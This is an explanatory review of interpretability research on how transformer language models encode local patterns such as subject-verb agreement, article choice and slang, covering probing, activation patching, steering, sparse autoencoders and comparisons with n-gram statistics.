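# How transformers encode local patterns of grammar and style: the evidence from inside the models

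## Local patterns and how researchers look for them inside a transformer

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. Much of their fluency consists of following local patterns, which are regularities of wording, grammar or style that show within a phrase or a sentence. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a prompt from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the right article is "an", because the word that fits next is "accountant". A person who types "That movie was straight fire", a slang example from *A Universal Vibe?* by Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), is more likely to add "gonna watch it again" than "I intend to view it a second time".

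The output shows that a model follows such a pattern but not how, since different computations could produce the same "are". The model might have seen "keys to the cabinet are" often enough in training to repeat it, or it might represent the subject as plural and produce a verb to match. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify the computation itself. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this aim to working back from a compiled program to readable source code.

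### One sentence on its way through a model

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token is a word or a piece of one, and "The keys to the cabinet" makes five. From these five, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming sixth. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training rewards the model only for giving high probability to the token that actually came next. That objective includes no rules about subjects, articles or slang, so the model learns how they are used only as a means to better predictions.

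Pythia-1b, a small open model that researchers often use for studies of grammar, gives an idea of the scale. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, and passes the five vectors through 16 layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

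Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it, so the final vector at "cabinet" is the token's original vector plus everything that the heads and neurons contributed at that position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the scores for the next token can be split up in the same way. Leaving aside a rescaling step, researchers can therefore calculate how much a particular attention head contributed to the score for "are" and how much to the score for "is".

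Attention heads move information from one position to another. At "cabinet", a head computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key vector (the term has nothing to do with cabinets) from the stream at each position up to and including "cabinet". It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. A function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at "cabinet" a weighted sum of what it has read:

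output at position i = sum over positions j ≤ i of (weight of j for i) × (stream at j) × W_OV

The query and key matrices determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrix W_OV determines what it copies. A mask prevents the head from reading positions later than i. Pythia-1b has eight heads in each layer.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons sit in the feed-forward block of each layer, 8,192 to a layer in pythia-1b, and process each position separately. A neuron compares the stream at one position with a fixed pattern of weights. The better the match, the higher its activation, and the more strongly it adds a fixed output vector to the stream. At the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "cabinet" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

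This anatomy limits how a model can arrive at "are". The information that the subject is plural enters at "keys", but the model predicts the verb at "cabinet". Neurons cannot move information between positions, so some attention head has to carry the subject's number forward, in one step or several. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal mechanism for agreement in which the model recognises and stores the subject's number, moves it to the position where it predicts the verb, and there favours the matching verb form. A small set of connected components that carries out one behaviour in this way is called a circuit.

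### Two senses of "local"

The word "local" has two easily confused meanings in discussions of these models. It can mean that the cue is close to the word it governs. It can also mean that the mechanism is simple and determines the next token from one or a few cues without using the rest of the text, though those cues may be thousands of tokens back.

The induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, is the clearest example of a simple mechanism that uses a distant cue. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A turns up again, the head raises the probability of B. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the name Dursley, which their tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first occurs, one attention head copies information from each token to the next, so the stream at "urs" now carries a mark meaning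 "D came before this". When a later sentence reaches "Mr D", the query of a second head, the induction head itself, matches positions with that mark. This head puts most of its weight on "urs" and copies it forward as the prediction. The procedure is the same whether the two mentions are ten tokens apart or five thousand, provided both fit into the text the model can take in at once.

The words in "an accountant" are adjacent, so the pattern is as local as possible, but the form of the article depends on a word the model has not yet written. A bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone, cannot tell whether "a" or "an" should follow "is". If a language model gets this right because it already represents "accountant" when it writes "an", it is using more than the statistics of adjacent words.

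Agreement lies somewhere between these cases. A bigram model predicts the verb from "cabinet" alone, which favours "is". An n-gram model predicts from the previous n−1 tokens, so n must be at least five to include "keys" here, and at least seven for "The keys to the old oak cabinet". Because the phrase between subject and verb can always grow, no fixed n is enough for every sentence. Yao and colleagues give this as the reason agreement resists simple statistical methods. The mechanism could still be local in the other sense, if a single head copies a single mark for "plural" from the subject, wherever it is.

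*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a study of whether language models detect incoherent stories, summarises how psychologists distinguish local from global coherence in reading. Readers achieve local coherence when they fit new information to the immediately preceding context, which short-term memory still holds. They achieve global coherence when they connect new information with earlier material that is no longer active in memory. The distinction does not carry over neatly to a transformer, because an attention head can attend to the first sentence of a story as directly as to the last. For a model, it is more useful to ask how much of the text a computation uses.

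Global consistency means that a whole text agrees with itself in facts, structure, voice or aim. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts consistency failures in long machine-written stories into five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the setting and its rules, factual detail, and narrative style, which includes shifts of tone and point of view. In one example, a lady in nineteenth-century London takes out an iPhone. In another, a patient's file and identity card bear different names. Each sentence is grammatical and reads smoothly, so the local patterns are intact even though the text contradicts itself. Consistency also does not prove that the model checked the whole text. An induction head that repeatedly copies "Dursley" will keep a character's name the same throughout a novel without any representation of who the character is.

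### Watching activations and changing them

With the simplest methods, researchers observe the model without changing it. In probing, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer and position, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. To study agreement, a researcher could record the stream at "cabinet" and at the corresponding word in other sentences, label each vector by whether the subject was singular or plural, and test the trained probe on sentences left out of its training. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is present at that layer and position, but not that the model uses it. Repeating this at each layer shows where the property becomes readable.

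Attention analysis looks at the weights that heads assign to earlier positions. If a head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys", and consistently does the same with the subjects of other sentences, it becomes a candidate for the component that carries grammatical number. The weights show where a head reads from but not how large a vector it copies, so Ferrando and colleagues also describe measures that account for the vector's size.

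Other methods intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and record how the output changes. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero. Because the model may never have received a zero there during training, many researchers instead substitute the component's average activation over a large set of sentences. If half of those sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average favours neither, and the rest of the model receives values closer to those it received in training.

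Activation patching replaces an activation with a specific alternative. It works best with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Rai and colleagues use this pair to explain the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-2. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the "key" sentence again, replaces the output of one component, such as the attention output of the tenth layer, with its stored value from the "keys" sentence, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. If the prediction moves from "is" towards "are", that component carries information about number. The researcher can also start with a corrupted input and restore components one at a time to find which ones bring back the right answer. Path patching refines the method by sending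 the changed value along only one connection between two components, so it tests that connection rather than everything the component feeds.

Steering changes what a model writes over a longer stretch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard recipe. Average the activations over texts that have some quality, average them over texts that lack it, and take the difference as a direction v. During generation, add a multiple of v to the residual stream:

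new stream = stream + α × v

α sets the strength of the push. When the two sets are casual and formal texts, a positive α should make the model's prose more casual if the model represents register (the level of formality) along something like a straight line.

All of these methods need a unit to work on, and single neurons are often a poor choice. Networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations in a more legible form. It expands an activation vector x into a much longer vector a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then reconstructs x from a. Training minimises

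squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (sum of the absolute values in a)

and the second term, the sparsity penalty, drives most entries of a to zero on any given input. Ideally each remaining entry answers to one recognisable property. The direction that belongs to an entry is a feature.

The slang study by Kialy and colleagues shows how researchers look for a feature of style. They took words with both a literal and a slang use, such as "fire" and "sick", and ran sentences of both kinds through Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. They scored each of 131,072 features by how often it was active on the word in slang sentences minus how often it was active on the word in literal ones. Because the same words appear in both kinds of sentence in each language they studied, a feature with a high score is unlikely to be simply detecting slang vocabulary, although it may still respond to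 other wording nearby.

A transcoder uses a few active features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. Researchers can therefore use it in place of the MLP when they trace how one feature drives another. Hanna and Ameisen based their analysis of "an" on transcoders. They interpreted each feature using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. The resulting circuit for the accountant prompt includes features for "accountant" that are active before the model has written the article. They then set such features to zero, or multiplied them by five, and measured the change in the probability of the correct article.

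### Putting numbers on necessity and sufficiency

To compare components, researchers need a scale. Yao and colleagues supply one for agreement. Call "The key to the cabinet" the base sentence and "The keys to the cabinet" the source sentence. The agreement gap G is the log-probability of the verb that is right for the base sentence minus the log-probability of its rival:

G = log p("is") − log p("are")

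A competent model has a positive gap, G_base, on the base sentence. The formula keeps the verbs in the same places for the source sentence, so that gap, G_source, should be negative. In practice, researchers average G over many pairs.

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researcher ablates a component, here by putting its average activation in place of the real one:

Nec = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

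A value of 0 means the ablation changed nothing, and 1 means the model now gives both verbs equal probability. The value is negative when removing a component improves agreement.

Sufficiency is the share of the behaviour that switches when the researcher patches only that component with its activation from the source sentence:

Suff = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

The denominator is the change caused by swapping the subject itself, so a value of 1 means that patching the component has the same effect on the verb as changing "key" to "keys".

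Over 192 pairs with the same structure as the cabinet sentences, Yao and colleagues found a gap of +3.48 on base sentences in pythia-1b and −3.48 on source sentences. In natural logarithms, a gap of 3.48 makes the right verb roughly 32 times as probable as its rival in a typical pair. Ablating one small circuit reduced the gap to +0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 per cent. Patching the same circuit brought the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83 per cent. At −2.29 the wrong verb is about ten times as probable as the right one, even though the subject of the sentence has not changed. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because with gaps as symmetrical as these the verbs become equally probable at a sufficiency of 50 per cent but only at a necessity of 100 per cent.

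Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, use "sufficient" in a stricter, stand-alone sense. They looked for a set of parameters that reproduces a bigram model's predictions when all other parameters, except the embeddings and normalisation, are set to zero. A head that carries number from subject to verb can score high on Suff because the rest of the network is still running, including earlier neurons that register the plural and later neurons that promote "are". If those neurons were set to zero, the head might not favour the right verb. Chang and Bergen also point out that a circuit can meet their criterion for sufficiency without being necessary, or be necessary without being sufficient. The first can happen when a circuit duplicates work done elsewhere, and the second when it performs only one indispensable step.

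### Three views of what the findings show

Researchers have used these tools to support different views of how local patterns arise, though few hold only one. One view is that the patterns come mostly from short-range word statistics. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks are evidence for this, although they present bigram prediction as a core on which more complex circuits build. A second view is that models compute with grammatical variables such as the number of the subject, which is how Yao and colleagues describe their agreement circuit. A third is that some word choices depend on words still to come. Hanna and Ameisen speak of latent planning when an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the open models it tested keep relying on the last word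 before a line break, even where the break itself carries information compatible with a plan. The views can all be right about different patterns, or about different parts of one model. They differ on whether the mechanisms for grammar follow a rule or a surface cue that usually agrees with it, and on whether a style is a set of word preferences or a state that lasts. They also give different reasons to expect, or to doubt, that mechanisms that use a few cues at a time can keep a long text consistent.

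## The case that short-range word statistics do most of the work

The argument for this view starts from the training objective, which rewards only predicting the next token. In ordinary text, the last few tokens narrow the choice a great deal, so learning which words tend to follow which is an easy way to reduce the error. More elaborate mechanisms only have to reduce the error that remains. The strongest version of the view holds that fluent grammar and idiom come mainly from a large store of such statistics, and that most of the machinery in a transformer looks them up and combines them. None of the researchers below goes quite that far, but a defender of the view would rely on their results.

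### A bigram table by hand

Suppose the whole training text consists of four sentences:

- the key to the cabinet is old
- the keys to the cabinet are old
- the cabinet is old
- the key is small

To make a bigram model, count how often each word follows each other word, then divide each count by the total for its row.

| Current word | Next words, with counts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | cabinet 3, key 2, keys 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
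| key | to 1, is 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| keys | to 1 | 1 |
| to | the 2 | 1 |
| cabinet | is 2, are 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| is | old 2, small 1 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| are | old 1 | 1 |

The table has no entry for "noun" or "verb", but it never puts a verb after "the" or an article after "is", because no such pair occurs in the four sentences. It can also generate new sentences, including ungrammatical ones such as "the keys to the cabinet is small", in which every adjacent pair of words occurs in the training text.

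Researchers usually compare models by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a token. After "the keys to the cabinet", the table gives the incorrect "is" a lower surprisal (0.41) than the correct "are" (1.10) because it uses only the row for "cabinet".

Longer n-grams would help, but there isn't enough text to estimate their frequencies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and most of the triples never occur in any training text. N-gram models therefore back off. If the last four tokens never appeared together in training, the model tries the last three, then the last two, until it finds a match.

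### Bigram predictions inside a trained transformer

Chang and Bergen looked for the equivalent of this table inside GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their method leaves every trained weight as it is and learns only which weights to keep. Each weight gets an extra number, which a sigmoid function squeezes into a mask value between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the weight by that value. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

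cross-entropy between the bigram distribution and the masked model's predictions + λ × (average mask value)

The first term rewards the masked model for predicting like a bigram table, and the second rewards it for using few weights. The sigmoid becomes slightly steeper at every step, so after 5,000 to 10,000 steps nearly all mask values are close to 0 or 1. Rounding them keeps the weights that form the subnetwork and sets the other weights the mask covers to zero.

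In all eight models tested, which had up to about a billion parameters, this procedure found a subnetwork whose surprisals correlate with those of a real bigram model at more than 0.95. The correlation rises as the mask keeps more weights and levels off at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights out of 805 million, or 0.17 per cent, are enough for a correlation of 0.959. The complete Pythia 1B's surprisals correlate with the bigram model's at only 0.632, compared with 0.737 for the much smaller Pythia 70M.

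The largest share of the kept weights is in the first MLP layer, a sensible place for a bigram table because it needs no information from other positions. Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map from each layer's activations to the final ones and measured how far the map had to rotate them. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduces the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. After one layer, the vector at each position has already turned a good part of the way from representing the current token to representing what may come next. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this rotation, while random subnetworks of the same size and layout mostly do not.

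When the researchers removed the bigram subnetwork and left the rest of the network intact, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. Removing equally many random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The researchers also used the masking procedure to find the small subnetwork that best imitates the full model, rather than a bigram table. In Pythia 1B, this subnetwork contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. When the penalty on size was high, such subnetworks made predictions closer to those of a bigram model than to those of the full model.

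### The same subnetworks in untrained models

A result in the paper's appendix complicates this, because the masking procedure also finds fairly good bigram subnetworks in models with random weights. In an untrained Pythia 1B, the best one reaches a correlation of 0.896, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. With trained embeddings and unembeddings and every other weight random, the correlation is 0.986. These numbers come from masks with no size penalty, which tend to keep about half of the weights.

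Choosing among hundreds of millions of random weights is itself a way of training a network, so finding a bigram subnetwork does not prove that ordinary training put it there. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method could be too strong a probe, but they give several reasons to think that the subnetworks in trained models are more than an artefact. Correlations are lower in random models, sometimes much lower (0.759, against 0.987 in a retrained GPT-2 small). Trained embeddings alone are not enough either. In Pythia 1B, they give a correlation of only 0.628 when every weight in the layers is zero. Chang and Bergen's main answer is that ablating the bigram subnetworks damages the model, and that these subnetworks overlap with the best small subnetworks.

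The random control matches the number of weights and their location, so the damage cannot come just from disturbing the first layer. The comparison shows that these weights matter to the model, but not that their function is to predict bigrams. The same weights may take part in many computations, and there is some sign that they do. Half a million weights give a bigram correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 of Pythia 1B's training, but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may partly convert the bigram weights to subtler predictions. They explicitly do not claim that a complete model makes bigram predictions in its early layers and then revises them.

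### Neurons that fire on particular words and phrases

If MLP layers store something like the rows of a bigram table, some neurons should fire on one word and promote the words that follow it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, had already found such neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron is off when its activation is exactly zero and on otherwise. They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it fired at least 95 per cent of the time when those tokens appeared.

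The largest model has 5,351 of these detectors. Most respond to variants of a single word. One fires on "weather", with or without a capital, and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Another fires on "school" and promotes "district", "girl" and "boy". The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers cover largely different tokens, so together they cover more than 10,000. Other neurons detect particular two-token and three-token phrases, and these too are more common in the larger models.

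To their surprise, Voita and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the token detectors also lower the score of the token that triggers them, so the "weather" neuron makes another "weather" less likely. This makes sense because layers only add to the residual stream, so the current token's embedding stays there until something cancels it. The suppression also fits the turn that Chang and Bergen measured, although the detectors are spread over many layers and the bigram subnetworks make most of the turn in the first layer.

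The detectors are suggestive but limited evidence for the general view. Each layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has more than 35,000 neurons, so the 5,351 detectors are a small fraction of the total. The method also involved only recording activations and reading output vectors. Without ablation, it doesn't measure how much worse the model would predict "patterns" without the "weather" neuron.

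### Reading the token before the current one

A neuron that responds to a two-token phrase depends on attention to bring it information about the first token. Researchers usually attribute this to a previous-token head, which puts most of its attention one step back. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) found that more than one head does this in at least one model.

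Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. Training shapes the subcomponents so that only a few matter on any given token. The rest must be removable in any combination, even one that an adversarial search has picked to do as much harm as possible. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, this method produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which 205 matter at a typical position.

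In the second layer, one head puts around 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. But the layer's largest query subcomponent and largest key subcomponent each span several heads and are active on nearly every token (96.7 and 99.8 per cent, respectively). Because they are almost always active, the match between them depends on the distance between tokens and carries almost no information about which words are present. The model rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text, so the dot product of a query and a key varies with how far apart they are. For this pair, it is highest over short distances.

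Ablating that one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query subcomponents changed little. Subtracting the pair's contribution to the attention scores removed attention to the recent past in every head that had a moderate amount of it. The heads also seem to copy different information about the preceding token, because the parts of the residual stream they read overlap little more than chance would predict. Braun and colleagues call the evidence from this overlap weak. If the heads do copy different information, the layer as a whole passes on more about the previous token than any one head could.

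The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and a few very common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, and some heads reach much further back for it than others. This information would help a model close a bracket or continue a bulleted list. Another pair links forms like "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", as in "it seems likely", but sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. This illustrates the statistical view well, because the mechanism behaves like a detector for two words that often occur together and only loosely tracks whether they belong to the same construction.

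All this evidence comes from one small model, and the decomposition is only approximate. When the researchers keep only the subcomponents their method marks as important, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training.

### Counting within the text itself

Besides learning statistics from its training data, a transformer can gather them from the text in front of it, using a basic mechanism called the induction head. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a more powerful version of this mechanism in *In-Context Language Learning*. They generated artificial languages from small random automata, machines that move among 4 to 12 hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. A transformer received 10 to 20 strings from a language absent from its training data and had to predict each next symbol, a task for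 which memorised word pairs are useless.

In a model with eight layers and one head in each, the researchers could trace the mechanism through the attention weights. The heads in the second and third layers each attend to the preceding token, so chaining them gives every position information about the two tokens before it. The head in the fifth layer then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. For example, if the text ends in "nh", it attends to every symbol that followed an earlier "nh". A model that had inferred the hidden automaton might instead attend to symbols from the same hidden state, but this head does not appear to.

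Akyürek and colleagues also compared next-token predictions using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a 3-gram model built from counts within the same text, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that explicitly tries to reconstruct the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weight them. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model, as one would expect if each extra token of context needs another step of copying.

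They also found that adding ready-made n-gram heads to models with 340 million parameters cut perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7 per cent on ordinary text. A more theoretical follow-up, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), analyses a simplified transformer without MLPs and concludes that solutions using shorter n-grams than the task requires are nearly stationary points of the training loss. The loss is almost flat at these points, so training could easily stall there before the model learns to use a longer context.

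Still, the 2024 experiments don't prove that transformers only count n-grams. The distances come from models trained on just 2,500 examples, and transformers with enough data predicted the languages better than the n-gram models did. Probes could also tell from the transformers' activations whether two positions shared a hidden state, and did so better than with other architectures. The activations therefore contained some information about the automaton, even if the attention head in the fifth layer did not follow it.

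### Function words settle early

If simple statistics come first and context later, the early layers should already predict words that depend mostly on those statistics. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models. They used the tuned lens, which learns a linear map for each layer to turn the residual stream there into a provisional next-token prediction. They recorded the layer at which the model's final choice first ranked highest.

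Determiners such as "the" and "a" became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, although those tokens make up only about a third of the model's final choices. Later layers changed roughly 80 per cent of these early predictions.

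Part of this pattern would arise by coincidence, because an early layer that nearly always proposes a very common word will be right whenever the final answer is that word. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by also recording the last time that each word crossed a given rank, which produced the same ordering. The lens is a harder problem, because it can display a prediction that the model has not computed. Chang and Bergen showed that a linear map applied directly to the input embeddings of Pythia 1B, before any layer has run, can already produce surprisals that correlate with a bigram model's at 0.936.

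To address concerns that the lens was biased towards common words, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with a thousandth of the usual updates for the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early layers, so the lens is unlikely to have merely learned to favour common words, though it may still do some of the predicting. The experiment is fairly good evidence that early activations contain enough information to guess a function word but usually too little to guess a noun. If so, the statistical view is strongest for articles, prepositions and punctuation.

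### How much of the output do n-gram rules match?

Another line of research compares a model's predictions with those of n-gram rules, without examining the model's insides. The best-known figures come from *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024). Nguyen trained transformers on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, and tabulated the n-grams in the same training data. For each of up to seven preceding tokens, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. Given "the tired dog", one rule would look up what follows those exact words in the training data, and another would look up what follows "the", any word, and "dog". There are 378 distinct rules.

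For every token in some held-out text, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top prediction. In one story, the model expected "play" after "Roxy loved to". The closest rule looked up contexts made of a full stop, any one word, and "loved to", and it also predicted "play". (The story went on with "climb".)

| Rules allowed, with up to seven tokens of context | Same top prediction, TinyStories | Same top prediction, Wikipedia |
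|---|---|---|
| One back-off rule, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that uses an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted 79 and 68 per cent. The 79 per cent on TinyStories is high, given that the model itself predicts the actual next token only about 70 per cent of the time. Nguyen also trained the same model five times on reshuffled data and found that where the five versions agreed, their predictions tended to be close to some rule, even for contexts that were rare in training. The match did not weaken as the models grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

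However, the procedure picks the rule for each token after seeing the model's answer. A rule fixed in advance does about 22 points worse on TinyStories and 24 points worse on Wikipedia. The difference is the value of knowing which earlier words matter, which the n-gram tables don't provide. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations of them. The gap is serious for a theory of grammar, because agreement mostly requires knowing that "keys" matters to the verb and "cabinet" does not. The match is also looser than the percentages suggest. Even with the best rule for every token, the average total variation distance from the model is 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, so the rule and the model often have the same top prediction but differ in the rest of the distribution.

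### Larger and newer models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the closest follow-up on larger models. The researchers examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that do not occur in the training data. They fitted one regression per checkpoint, rather than picking a rule for each token, to predict a word's log-probability from its frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, these three measures account for up to 98 per cent of the variance. The share then falls, but after the first steps it never drops below half, even in the largest models.

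This is a fairer test than Nguyen's because each of the three factors has the same weight for every word, but it supports a weaker claim. Similarity in meaning depends on the whole preceding context and ignores word order, so it is not a short-range statistic in the n-gram sense. The trend with model size is also evidence against the strong view. Large models end up about as close to 5-gram predictions as small ones, but they move much further away from single-word and two-word statistics. The fit declines most in the largest Pythia models, at the stage of training when they begin to beat smaller models on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that those models are probably responding to more complex cues by then.

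Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, report a clearer decline in how closely predictions match 5-gram scores as models grow. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings, and at least 100 people had supplied the next word for each. The rank correlation between a model's predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for Pythia-70M and 0.44 for Pythia-2.8B. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top five guesses of Pythia-160M include "new", a word that often follows "a" and has little to do with bees. Those of Pythia-2.8B include "colony" and what is probably the beginning of "wasp".

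The two studies are probably compatible, although reliance on 5-grams grows with model size in one and shrinks in the other. The study where it shrinks used sentence beginnings that psychologists wrote for experiments. The last four words of these beginnings will rarely occur together in Wikipedia, so a 5-gram model with back-off often uses much shorter contexts, and in both studies larger models depend less on those. Neither study repeats the rule-matching or automaton experiments on a larger model, and 12 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

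N-gram methods have also improved. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) introduces a hierarchical n-gram model with contexts of up to 32 tokens and compares it with transformers that have the same number of parameters and training steps. The n-gram model's error kept falling as it grew, while the error of shallow transformers levelled off.

Some developers now give their transformers an n-gram table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that separates the storage of fixed patterns from computation. At each position, Engram takes the last two or more tokens, merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", and hashes the sequence to get an address in a large table of vectors. The lookup depends only on those tokens. The model then compares the retrieved vector with its residual stream to compute a gate that sets how much of the vector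 to let in. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in two of its blocks. The gates open for fixed phrases and multi-token names, and close when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *The COUNT* (2026) instead uses actual counts, storing the most frequent continuations of each n-gram in a frozen table and adding them, as a vector, to the model's input.

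These designs show that a good deal of what a language model needs can come from a lookup keyed to the last few tokens, but they don't show how a transformer without a table works. They also include a gate, evidently because the model needs to draw on more of the text to determine when to use the lookup's result.

### What matching predictions cannot show

Two systems can agree on most tokens for different reasons. In "The cabinet is old", a bigram table predicts "is" because "is" often follows "cabinet", while a model that tracks the subject predicts "is" because "cabinet" is the subject and singular. Most English verbs have no misleading noun between them and their subject, so the two would usually give the same answer. High agreement with n-grams therefore doesn't show which kind of model is making the predictions.

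N-gram counts also reflect grammar. "Keys are" is more common than "keys is" because the people who wrote the training text followed the rule for agreement. A model that learned only the counts would therefore follow the rule most of the time, and the predictions of a model that learned the rule perfectly would correlate with the counts. A regression on 5-gram probability cannot show which of the two a model learned, however much of the variance it explains.

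Averages over tokens also give every token equal weight. At the rates Nguyen reports, a 20-token sentence contains about four tokens in TinyStories, and about six in Wikipedia, for which no rule's top prediction matches the model's. If one token in a hundred were a verb with a misleading noun in front of it, a system that got all of them wrong would lose only one percentage point of overall agreement. Nguyen also thinks that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem on mathematics takes a conceptual grasp of language beyond word-level associations with the training data.

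A minimal pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" makes a better test. Both phrases end in the same three words, so a model that predicts "is" after the first and "are" after the second has used the earlier noun. The test leaves open what information the model extracted from that noun.

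## The case that models compute with grammatical variables

A model could pass the minimal-pair test with "key" and "keys" by relying on thousands of separate associations, such as one from "keys" to "are" and another from "doctors" to "were". It could also extract the noun's number and use that to determine the verb form. The second view of local patterns holds that models do the latter, using a grammatical variable. This is a quantity, computed somewhere between the noun and the verb, that represents singular or plural regardless of the particular noun or verb. If models have such a variable, the same components should respond to plural nouns in general, and changing the variable alone should change the form of many different verbs.

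### Why a fixed window is not enough

A verb can be farther from its subject than any fixed n-gram window reaches. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", where a window would have to span 12 words to include both "building" and "is". Nouns between the subject and the verb can also mislead a model. The paper calls such a noun an agreement attractor if it has the opposite number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are".

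N-gram models make errors even when the subject and verb both fit within their window. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen trained a 5-gram model on 90 million words of Wikipedia and compared the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. When the verb directly followed its subject, the model gave the correct version the higher probability 79 per cent of the time. It got some sentences wrong because the noun and verb had never occurred together in training, so it fell back on whichever verb form was more frequent.

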